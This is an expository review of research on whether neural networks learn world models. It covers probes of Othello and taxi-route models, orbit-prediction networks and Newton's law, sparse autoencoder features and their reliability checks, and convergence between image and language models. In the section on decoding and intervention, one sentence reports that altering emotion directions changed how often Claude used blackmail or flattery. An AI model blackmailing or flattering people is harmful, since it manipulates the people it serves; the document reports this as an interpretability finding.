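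Very small networks can also use evidence about hidden causes. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes 45 transformers with 4,051 weights each, trained on sequences whose tokens depend on hidden causes. The transformers predicted accurately, and what they learned about the tokens matched the roles of the underlying causal variables.

### A street map with impossible streets

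A model can make legal predictions without an accurate map. If drivers can go straight on at 19 of every 20 junctions in a city, a model that always outputs "straight on" gives a valid direction 95% of the time without tracking the driver's location.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues proposed two stricter tests for models that generate routes. If two routes end at the same junction, the model should accept the same continuations after both. If they end at different junctions, the model should accept at least one continuation after one route that it rejects after the other. A model can fail either test even when nearly every turn it proposes is valid.

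Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in New York City. The models gave valid turns and usually found the destination, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets that couldn't exist. Performance fell sharply when the researchers forced detours on the models. A detour takes the car off the usual routes to its destination, where a model without a coherent map has little basis for predicting the next turn.

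They applied the same tests to Othello. According to Cao and colleagues, the network trained on championship games would accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. Random play reaches the same boards by many routes, so a network gains more from representing the board.

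### Testing what a network finds easy to learn

A probe shows what one can read from a network's activations, and the taxi tests show whether its outputs are consistent. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, wanted to know whether a network uses the world's states when it learns something new. Their method, the inductive bias probe, goes as follows when a world has finitely many states:

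1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Label 100 input sequences according to the state that each one leads to.
3. Train a copy of the network further on these examples.
4. Record the copy's answers on other sequences.
5. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.
6. Compare the answers for pairs of sequences across all the copies.

One of their worlds is a row of five positions. The sequences consist of moves right, moves left and pauses, starting from the first position. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end at the second position, so a network that learns in terms of position should give them the same label whatever the random labels were. With m_D for the copy trained on dataset D, and φ(x) for the state that x leads to, the two scores are

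R-IB = Pr[m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − Pr[m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

R-IB measures whether the network gives the same answers for inputs in the same state, and D-IB measures whether it gives different answers for inputs in different states. Both are necessary, because a network that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB without distinguishing any states. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

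On the row of five positions, every network tested made only legal moves. An LSTM scored 0.78 for respecting states and 0.92 for distinguishing them, but a transformer scored only 0.48 and 0.68. The results for Othello were harder to interpret. The last column of the table shows how accurately each network learned to predict which colour had more discs, a task that depends only on the board.

| Network | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy on the new task (%) |
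|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no Othello training | 0.44 | 0.68 | 79 |
| LSTM, trained on Othello | 0.56 | 0.61 | 90 |
| Transformer, no Othello training | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75 |
| Transformer, trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 | 96 |

Training on Othello lowered the transformer's scores on the probe, yet it clearly gave the transformer knowledge of the board that helped with the new task. Vafa and colleagues report a strong correlation between the probe scores and performance on such tasks, but they give only its size, not its direction. Calculating it from their published scores gives the same size (0.97 for one of the tasks) and shows that it is negative, meaning that networks with higher combined scores did worse on the new tasks. This pattern is partly due to one untrained network with an extreme score. So a low score on this probe doesn't show that a network lacks useful knowledge of the state.

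The probe gives better evidence about which distinctions networks learn first. The trained transformer scored 0.63 at distinguishing Othello boards with different legal moves, but 0.46 at distinguishing different boards with the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues also trained another kind of network to draw the board, and its mistakes often left the set of legal moves unchanged. The networks had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move.

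This is consistent with the results from linear probes, which were trained on a huge number of labelled positions and recovered the board almost perfectly from Othello-GPT. A network can represent the whole board and still rely on the features that matter most for its original task when it has only 100 examples to learn from.

### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

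In Newton's theory, the state of a planet and its star consists of their relative position, relative velocity and masses. Vafa and colleagues used a version of the inductive bias probe whose labels were simple functions of this state. The trained network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

They also trained it further to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

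F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After learning from 1% of the force arrows in our own solar system, the network drew the rest badly. A simple method that received the true state did well.

Symbolic regression searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. It produced five different laws when run on the network's predictions for five samples from a larger set of simulated systems. One law made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The comparison method gave Newton's formula every time.

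These formulas are weaker evidence against the network than they seem, because a light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass. Two such planets on the same orbit move identically even if one is 10,000 times heavier, but the force on the heavier one is 10,000 times as strong. The simulated planets' masses varied by that much. The network received only positions, without the masses given to the comparison method, so even a model that had learned Newton's laws perfectly would have had difficulty predicting the forces. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the training data.

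The objection doesn't explain the incorrect force arrows. The forces were rescaled within each orbit, which removes the effect of the planet's mass, and the true force always points towards the Sun. In another version, the two bodies had similar masses, which an observer can work out from their motions. The network still produced a wrong law, with the force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

Three leading language models of 2025 also did badly when Vafa and colleagues gave them an orbit and ten of its 450 force values. Their training data certainly included Newton's law, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces.

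### Seven thousand unrelated places

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. Each bin is about 0.014 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so the Earth's orbit spans some 140 of them. The network starts with a random list of numbers for each token, so it has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

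Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had only partly done so. The best linear reading of its tokens accounted for 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. Through this reading, a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds. In smaller experiments with simple waves, the unexplained share followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

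A network can't compute a force that depends on distance if it can't measure distance. This explanation is plausible, but a poor map of the positions is hard to reconcile with such accurate predictions. The network may also have encoded the positions nonlinearly, a possibility Liu and colleagues mention.

Giving the network coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem, but small errors build up when the network predicts from its own predictions, and the predicted planet soon falls into the Sun or flies off. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the network to correct for errors. With well-chosen noise, these networks predicted orbits better than networks that used bins at every dataset size the researchers tested.

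The networks still didn't learn Newton's approach. Given 100 earlier positions, they represented the size and shape of the ellipse, as Kepler had. The force appeared clearly only when Liu and colleagues cut the context to two positions. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity a linear probe could recover.

| Quantity | 100 positions | 2 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Size, shape and orientation of the ellipse | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
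| Gravitational force | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Two positions are enough because they give both the planet's place and its velocity. If the time between them, Δt, is short, the next position is approximately

r_next = 2r_now − r_before + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. Take a circular orbit with a radius of 1, a star whose pull at that distance is 1, and a time step of 0.2. If the planet moves from (1, 0) to (0.9801, 0.1987), the formula puts it next at (0.9209, 0.3894). The true position is (0.9211, 0.3894).

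The same formula weakens the evidence from the probe. Rearranged, it gives the acceleration as a fixed weighted sum of three positions. A linear probe can therefore read the force from any network that keeps its two input positions and accurately computes the next one, whether or not the network computes force as a separate step. The simulated star also had the same mass in every orbit, so the network never had to infer it. And Vafa and colleagues had measured how networks learn new tasks, which Liu and colleagues didn't test. Their reply shows that data format and context length strongly affect what one can read from a network, but it doesn't yet show that a network trained their way would use Newton's laws to learn new physics.

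### Adding physics to the predictor

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the 7,000 bins and helped the networks in other ways. In one version, the network was also trained to output the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, this cut the average squared error of its long forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14. With a different quantity, which isn't conserved, the average error was 2.02, although the conserved quantity gave a lower error in only three of the five runs.

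They also repeated the test with force arrows, scoring each prediction by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ordinary next-token training scored 0.34 on average. Measuring positions relative to the star, and training the network to predict how its own activations would change as the planet moved, raised the average to 0.54. When they doubled the star's mass without further training, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.41. These figures come from a single training run, and a network that averages 0.54 is still far from reliably predicting that gravity pulls towards the star. But they show that coarse tokens alone don't determine what a network can learn about forces.

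Tests on more complicated physics also give mixed results. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) covers eight kinds of physical system and five network designs. More complex data, pretraining and larger models helped in some cases but didn't reliably make the networks robust to changed conditions. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) finds that models trained only to predict video reproduce physical laws "to varying degrees". In one comparison, two models trained from scratch fitted the data more closely than models pretrained on other video, but failed on unfamiliar scenes that the pretrained models could handle.

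### Is an ellipse less real than a force?

Liu and colleagues treat Kepler's description as curve-fitting and Newton's as the real mechanism, but code length doesn't support this ranking for their data. Both descriptions need four numbers to specify an orbit in a plane around a known star. Kepler's uses the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse, and the time when the planet is closest to the star. Newton's uses two numbers for the starting position and two for the starting velocity. Both then give exactly the same positions so, like the two models of the barometer, they compress the records equally well, apart from the few bits needed to state the laws.

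Kepler's ellipse is related to Newton's force much as Dennett's glider is to Conway's rule. An astronomer who knows the ellipse can calculate directly where the planet will be in 50 years, without working through all the steps in between as they would if they knew only the force. Predictions from the ellipse are also less sensitive to noise. If each position is off by 0.01, the velocity calculated from two of them is off by about 0.07 in each direction, which can misplace a planet by most of its orbit's radius after 50 steps. Fitting a curve to 100 positions averages out much of the error. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the networks with longer contexts predicted more accurately.

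Both are therefore real patterns by Dennett's criterion and by Wallace's test of usefulness. The choice between them depends on the learner's memory and on the noise, as Dennett's and Gładziejewski's views suggest. The stricter definition that McAllister attributes to Ladyman and Ross would favour Newton's law once the data include bodies that pull on each other. But it would also favour general relativity over Newton's law, because general relativity accounts for a slow rotation of Mercury's orbit that Newton's law doesn't fully explain.

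Newton's law of gravity applies to more situations than the ellipse does. If a second star passes by, the planet's path is no longer an ellipse, but Newton's law can still predict it by adding the second star's pull to the first's. Liu and colleagues suggest that their short-context network would therefore perform better in unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this. Since every orbit in its training data had a star of the same mass, the network may have learned only the pull of a star of that mass.

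This fits poorly with Sutskever's argument that better compression should bring a network closer to the causes of its data. On these orbits, the networks that predicted best had learned the ellipse, and Liu and colleagues obtained a clear representation of the force only by removing information that improved the predictions. Learning the force would improve a network's predictions on more varied data, with passing stars and stars of different masses, but it doesn't on a collection of undisturbed orbits.

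## How far features found in large models reflect what was learned

Researchers who train a network on a simulated solar system know which quantities to look for inside it, but nobody has such a list for a model trained on internet text. A probe can detect only what somebody thought to test for, such as latitude. Interpretability researchers have therefore built tools that find candidate features without being given a list. These tools also learn from data, so they need controls that separate the structure in the model from the structure the tool adds.

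### A dictionary for activations

Single neurons make poor features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the activations. This works if only a few properties are present at a time.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to recover those directions. From a list of activations x, it computes

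z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The list z has one entry for each item in a dictionary, which is usually many times longer than x, and the function σ sets most of these entries to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction for one item, so x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from a few directions. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ,

where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and the second keeps z sparse. (TopK, a common variant, simply keeps the k largest entries.) Researchers then read the passages that activate an item most strongly, or have a language model read them, and describe what the passages have in common.

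### Features in Claude

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE had trained only on text. Others responded to people, cities and abstract topics such as errors in computer code. When the researchers held the bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

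The features' response across languages and images is the most impressive finding, because no particular word or spelling can explain it. However, the dictionary of features was incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how features combine in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method related to the SAE. When the model correctly gave Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas were active in the steps leading to the answer. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. They reported that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

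### What the maps add to word associations

Gurnee and Tegmark's maps came from probes rather than SAEs and covered time as well as space. For the largest Llama-2 model, a linear probe scored 0.84 on historical figures' years of death and 0.75 on the dates of news headlines. Leaving a century out of the fitting raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119, whereas leaving out a country had more than doubled the error for places. *More than Correlation* (2023) reports similar maps of cities in two other language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo.

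Karkada and colleagues' theory explains why such maps can be linear. Suppose x is the time of year, running from −1 to 1, and two months co-occur less often the further apart they are, at a rate set by σ. Apart from a common scale, the word vectors then have the coordinates

aₙ cos(πnx) and aₙ sin(πnx), with aₙ² = 2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²),

for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first pair draws a circle, and the later pairs add smaller and faster ripples. For years of history, the curve doesn't close, but each extra wave lets a linear probe read the date more precisely. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in large language models too.

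Barenholtz's averaged word vectors were at a disadvantage in the comparison with Llama-2, because a name like Paris or Washington gets the same vector whichever place or person is meant. He therefore also tested static vectors for Wikipedia articles, where each vector represents one specific place or person.

| Representation | R² for latitude | Median error (km) | R² for year of death | Median error (years) |
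|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, averaged over the name | 0.48 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Static vector for the article | 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

For historical figures, fixed associations do about as well as the language model. For places, Llama-2 is clearly more precise, but the overall score measures this poorly, because someone who knew only each place's country and always guessed the average position of places there would score 0.96.

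A further test by Barenholtz gives better evidence of a map. He removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear formula could predict from a place's country. A probe trained on the remainder could no longer locate places on the globe, but it still ordered them within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. So the model holds some geography finer than country labels, and simple word associations account for only part of it. But when Barenholtz left out a whole continent, probes on every representation did worse than guessing the average position.

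### Readable features in random networks

Researchers often score SAE features automatically. One language model writes a description of a feature, and a model then uses the description to predict which words activate it. If the predictions are accurate, researchers consider the feature interpretable.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this score on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They fitted SAEs to the trained models and to copies with random weights. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. Scores fell to near chance only when each token received a new random vector each time it appeared.

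Random networks do well because they preserve the identity of words. If activations have the form x = Dz, where z is sparse, multiplying them by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has new directions but the same z. One feature from an untrained network was easy to describe because it responded to the word "trainers". Features like this track real patterns in the text that the network didn't learn.

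The score therefore can't show that a feature came from training. This doesn't mean that trained models' features are no better than those of random models, and Heap and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude that. The two kinds of model did differ by another measure: features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features in random models responded to only one or a few.

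### Random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs explained 71% of the variation. But three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

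The true features of a real model aren't known, so the researchers compared trained SAEs with versions in which they had fixed or restricted one part at random. The table shows results for one SAE design on Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion weights. "Finding concepts" measures how well the single best feature identifies something like a text's sentiment, where guessing would score 0.50.

| SAE | Variation explained | Finding concepts | Editing facts |
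|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automatic interpretability, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) with restricted directions scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90. The paper's main comparison sets the fully trained SAE against whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline matched it on all of them. Across two models and several layers, the fully trained SAE always explained significantly more variation, and it did significantly better in about two thirds of the comparisons on the other two tasks.

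The baselines could also learn. In the second row, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, it could still turn until it had a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any useful feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The experiment shows that an SAE can pass the standard tests without accurate directions. This is a serious problem for the tests, but much weaker evidence that SAEs learn nothing.

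The dictionary's size helps explain its good scores. It has 73,728 directions, or about 170 million numbers, so some directions will match any given concept by luck. Millhouse would count all those numbers toward the complexity of the interpretation.

### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE uncovered a model's own list of features, training it again from other random starting weights should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the lists often differ. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of the same feature in the second SAE. The SAEs shared 42% of their features for a Pythia model with 160 million weights, and 30% for Llama 3 with eight billion weights, where the SAEs had a larger dictionary. Many of the unshared features had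 good descriptions, so any single SAE misses features that people would find meaningful.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features responded mostly to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

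The unstable features weren't just noise either, because together they covered much the same region of the activations in every run. In an artificial example, the researchers put 20 features in a single plane and 80 elsewhere. SAEs reliably recovered the 80, but described the plane with different directions in each run. A region that recurs across runs can therefore be a real property of the model even when the directions used to describe it are artifacts of the SAE.

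Stability also distinguished trained networks from random ones, which automatic descriptions had not done reliably. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the features' descriptions could still score well. A feature that returns in every run may still reflect an artifact of the dataset, since all the runs use the same data.

The size of a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) dictionary also affects which features it finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that larger SAEs add information that smaller ones miss, but also merge simple features into combinations (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*). One feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

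Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain why features merge in larger dictionaries. Three colours and three shapes need six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. If the blue and square directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the sparsity penalty for a blue square falls from 2 to about 1.4. The code does not get shorter, however. If all combinations are equally common, naming a blue square takes log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits, with either dictionary, and the dictionary of nine takes more bits to store. An SAE's loss can therefore be lower for a description that is worse by MDL. This weakens the case for treating an SAE's features as the model's own units, though Leask and colleagues still think SAEs can be useful tools.

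### Decoding and intervention

Even a random network carries information about its input, so decoding information from a model doesn't alone show that the model learned it or uses it. Interventions test whether the model uses it, which is why editing the Othello model's internal board state gave better evidence than reading it with probes.

The most active features often differ from those that most affect the model's answer. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant had played. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal most affected the answer.

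Interventions can also correct a feature's description. Gurnee and Tegmark set single neurons in the smallest Llama-2 model to zero and looked for the words whose loss rose most. For one "space neuron", most of these words were codes for tropical climates. In the worst case, the probability the model gave the right code fell about eightfold. The model uses this neuron, but perhaps more as a detector of hot places than as a general coordinate.

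In a 2026 study, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic derived directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories that never named the emotion. Barenholtz applied the same method to 12 emotions using averaged word vectors, and it picked the right emotion for 41% to 51% of new stories, compared with 8% by chance. The vocabulary that surrounds an emotion is therefore enough for much of the decoding. But Sofroniew and colleagues also found that changing these directions altered how often Claude used blackmail or flattery, and a comparison with word vectors can't explain that effect.

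Interventions can mislead as well:

- **Unnatural activations.** Holding a feature at ten times its maximum puts the network in a state that ordinary text never produces. This shows what the direction can do, which may differ from what it normally does. Swapping Texas for California is more convincing because it predicts one particular answer.
- **Help from the tool.** The fact-editing test in the table above trains a mask to choose which features to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris". An edit succeeds if the model moves Paris to Japan but still gives French as its language. With so many directions to choose from, the mask can do this even when the directions are nearly random.
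- **Backup mechanisms.** Removing a feature may change nothing because another part of the network does the same job, so a failed intervention doesn't prove that the feature is idle.
- **Patterns of the dataset.** A network that diagnoses pneumonia from the type of scanner would also change its diagnosis if someone edited its scanner feature. Intervention shows that the network uses a pattern, which may still be a pattern of the dataset.

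### Checking features against biology

Checking whether a feature tracks something in the world requires evidence from outside the model. Biology has plenty of such evidence, because researchers have spent decades recording what parts of proteins and genomes do, for reasons unrelated to neural networks.

A protein is a chain built from 20 common kinds of amino acid. ESM-2 learned by filling in hidden amino acids in millions of protein sequences, with no information about what the proteins do. In *InterPLM* (preprint 2024, *Nature Methods* 2025), Elana Simon and James Zou trained SAEs on ESM-2's activations. They compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators mark binding sites, structural motifs and other regions.

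They treated each feature as a detector and scored it with

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where P is the share of the amino acids it picks out that really belong to the concept, and R is the share of the concept's regions that it finds. A feature with P = 0.6 and R = 0.7 scores 0.65, and anything above 0.5 counted as a match. Thousands of features and hundreds of concepts give many chances for a lucky match, so Simon and Zou chose the pairs on one set of proteins and scored them on another.

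In the preprint, up to 2,548 features per layer matched a concept, covering up to 143 concepts, compared with at most 46 single neurons per layer, covering 15 concepts. The researchers also scrambled ESM-2's weights and trained new SAEs on the result, a control on which language-model features had done poorly. The new SAEs still found features for individual kinds of amino acid, but not for the more complex concepts in the database. In this case, the outside labels distinguished what the network had learned from what its input already contained.

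Two further results go beyond matching labels. One feature responds to the repeats in collagen, where every third amino acid is glycine. Amplifying it at one position also raised the model's probability for glycine at other positions in the repeat. Another feature, for a short motif called the Nudix box, responded to a protein that Swiss-Prot had not labelled with the motif, and a second database supported the match. Ladyman and Ross require a real pattern to yield successful predictions like this one, about a case nobody had labelled.

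But curators infer many of the labels from how similar a protein's sequence is to others, so a network that merely grouped similar sequences would match some labels without tracking what the proteins do. Labels based on laboratory measurements of a protein's structure don't have this weakness. Many features also matched the same concept. The network may store a regularity in fragments, as Freeborn would expect, or the SAE may have split it.

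Similar results exist for DNA. Garyk Brixi and colleagues reported in 2025 that Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from across the tree of life, has features for the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and the parts they cut out. Another feature responds both to viral DNA inside bacterial genomes and to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a record of past infections, which suggests that it tracks more than a single familiar sequence.

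Most features in the ESM-2 dictionaries matched nothing in Swiss-Prot. Some may represent biology that nobody has described yet, and others may be artifacts of the sparse autoencoder. Laboratory experiments could distinguish the two, but automatic descriptions can't.

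## Whether agreement between models shows a shared world

Biologists can check a protein model's features against decades of laboratory records. No such record exists for most of what large models learn, but researchers can compare a model with another trained on different data. If a network trained only on photographs and a network trained only on text arrange things in the same way, the arrangement may come from the world that both kinds of data describe.

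In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, which here correspond to images and texts. The hypothesis is close to Sutskever's description of text as a projection of the world, but it adds the testable prediction that better models should resemble each other more.

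### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why networks might converge. Fewer solutions work for many tasks than for a few, so networks that perform more tasks have less room to differ. If there is a best solution, larger networks are more likely to be able to express it. Networks also share a bias toward simple functions, which further narrows the range of solutions they learn. All three reasons would apply equally to networks converging on the peculiarities of a shared dataset.

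They also prove convergence for an idealised world, in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. The proof concerns contrastive learners, which train by distinguishing observations that occurred close together from random pairs. With enough data, the dot product of a learner's activations for observations a and b approaches

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + a constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability of finding the two close together. If waves and gulls each make up 10% of observations, chance alone would put them together in 1% of pairs. If they actually make up 4%, the first term is log 4. In this world, pictures of waves and gulls occur together exactly as often as descriptions of them, so a learner that sees pictures and one that reads text end up with the same table of similarities.

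Real photographers and writers choose different events to record. Captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues concede that a picture can't easily convey a belief in the freedom of speech. But they found that language models agreed more closely with image models when captions were longer. They also found, roughly as the theory predicts, that neighbouring pixels in small photographs and colour words in language models both gave an arrangement of colours similar to the one people perceive.

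### Two measures of similarity

To compare two networks, researchers show both the same items, or show pictures to one and the matching captions to the other, and compare which items each network places close together. They can't compare the networks neuron by neuron, because the networks may have different numbers of neurons in a different order.

Nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at the closest items. If N_A(i) is the set of the k items nearest to item i in network A, and N_B(i) is the same set in network B, the score is the average over all items of

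|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every pair of items. Let K_ij be the dot product of network A's activations for items i and j, after subtracting its average activation, and let L_ij be the same for network B. Then

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²).

Both measures run from 0 to 1. They can disagree, as in this example of two networks with a single neuron each:

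| | Cat | Dog | Car | Bus | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap for k = 1 is perfect. But network A puts the vehicles between the animals and the fruit, while network B puts the animals in the middle, and the CKA is only 0.25.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that could do more tasks were more alike. They then compared image models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and measured the fraction that the two models shared. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the image models. The highest score was 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance, and Huh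 and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong agreement. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), another measure of similarity, showed only a very weak trend, even between models trained on the same kind of data.

### Similarity by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score higher without being more alike. One reason is their width, the number of activations in a layer. If someone shuffles the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, the average CKA is

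√(d_A d_B) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of items, and d_A and d_B are the effective numbers of dimensions in which each network's activations vary. This version of the formula comes from Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*. With 1,024 items, two networks that vary in 100 dimensions score 0.10 on shuffled captions, and two that vary in 400 score 0.39. The chance level for neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), whatever the width.

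Depth also inflates scores. Researchers don't know in advance which layers should match, so they usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. With two 12-layer networks, there are 144 chances of a lucky match, and with two 40-layer networks there are 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions many times and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. This gives a threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. A raw score s then becomes

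max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. The distances between close neighbours didn't match after the correction either. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on which items are near each other.

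### Whether the correction removes too much

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that the correction itself can make the trend in CKA disappear. The threshold depends mainly on the layers with the highest chance similarity, which may not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.40 and its threshold is 0.10, so its corrected score is 0.33. A larger model has a best score of 0.50, but one very high-dimensional layer raises its threshold to 0.30. Its corrected score is 0.29, which is lower than the small model's even though its best score was higher.

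The table shows how CKA with image models changed with size in four families of language model. A value of 1 means that CKA always rises with size, and −1 means that it always falls.

| Family | Best layers, raw | Best layers, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With the layers fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the correction never changed the direction of the trend. So global convergence remains possible, but the evidence for it is thin. Two of the model families had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. The results also depend on how the activations are rescaled. With a simpler rescaling method, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. This reversal is a problem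 for both sides, because it also affects the measure that had survived the correction.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the important distinction is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure. They connected all the items in each network using the set of links with the smallest total length, called a minimum spanning tree. After correction, better models still agreed more on which links belonged to the tree, but this trend flattened as the test required link lengths to match more closely. However, the tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those shared by image and language models. The tree therefore adds little evidence of global agreement.

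### The same categories in a different order

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with far more pictures. As the collection grew from 1,024 pictures to 15 million, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between two image models or two language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62.

In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a photographed car may be the only other car. In a large one, the image model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption naming the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, instead of the nearest ten items, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew.

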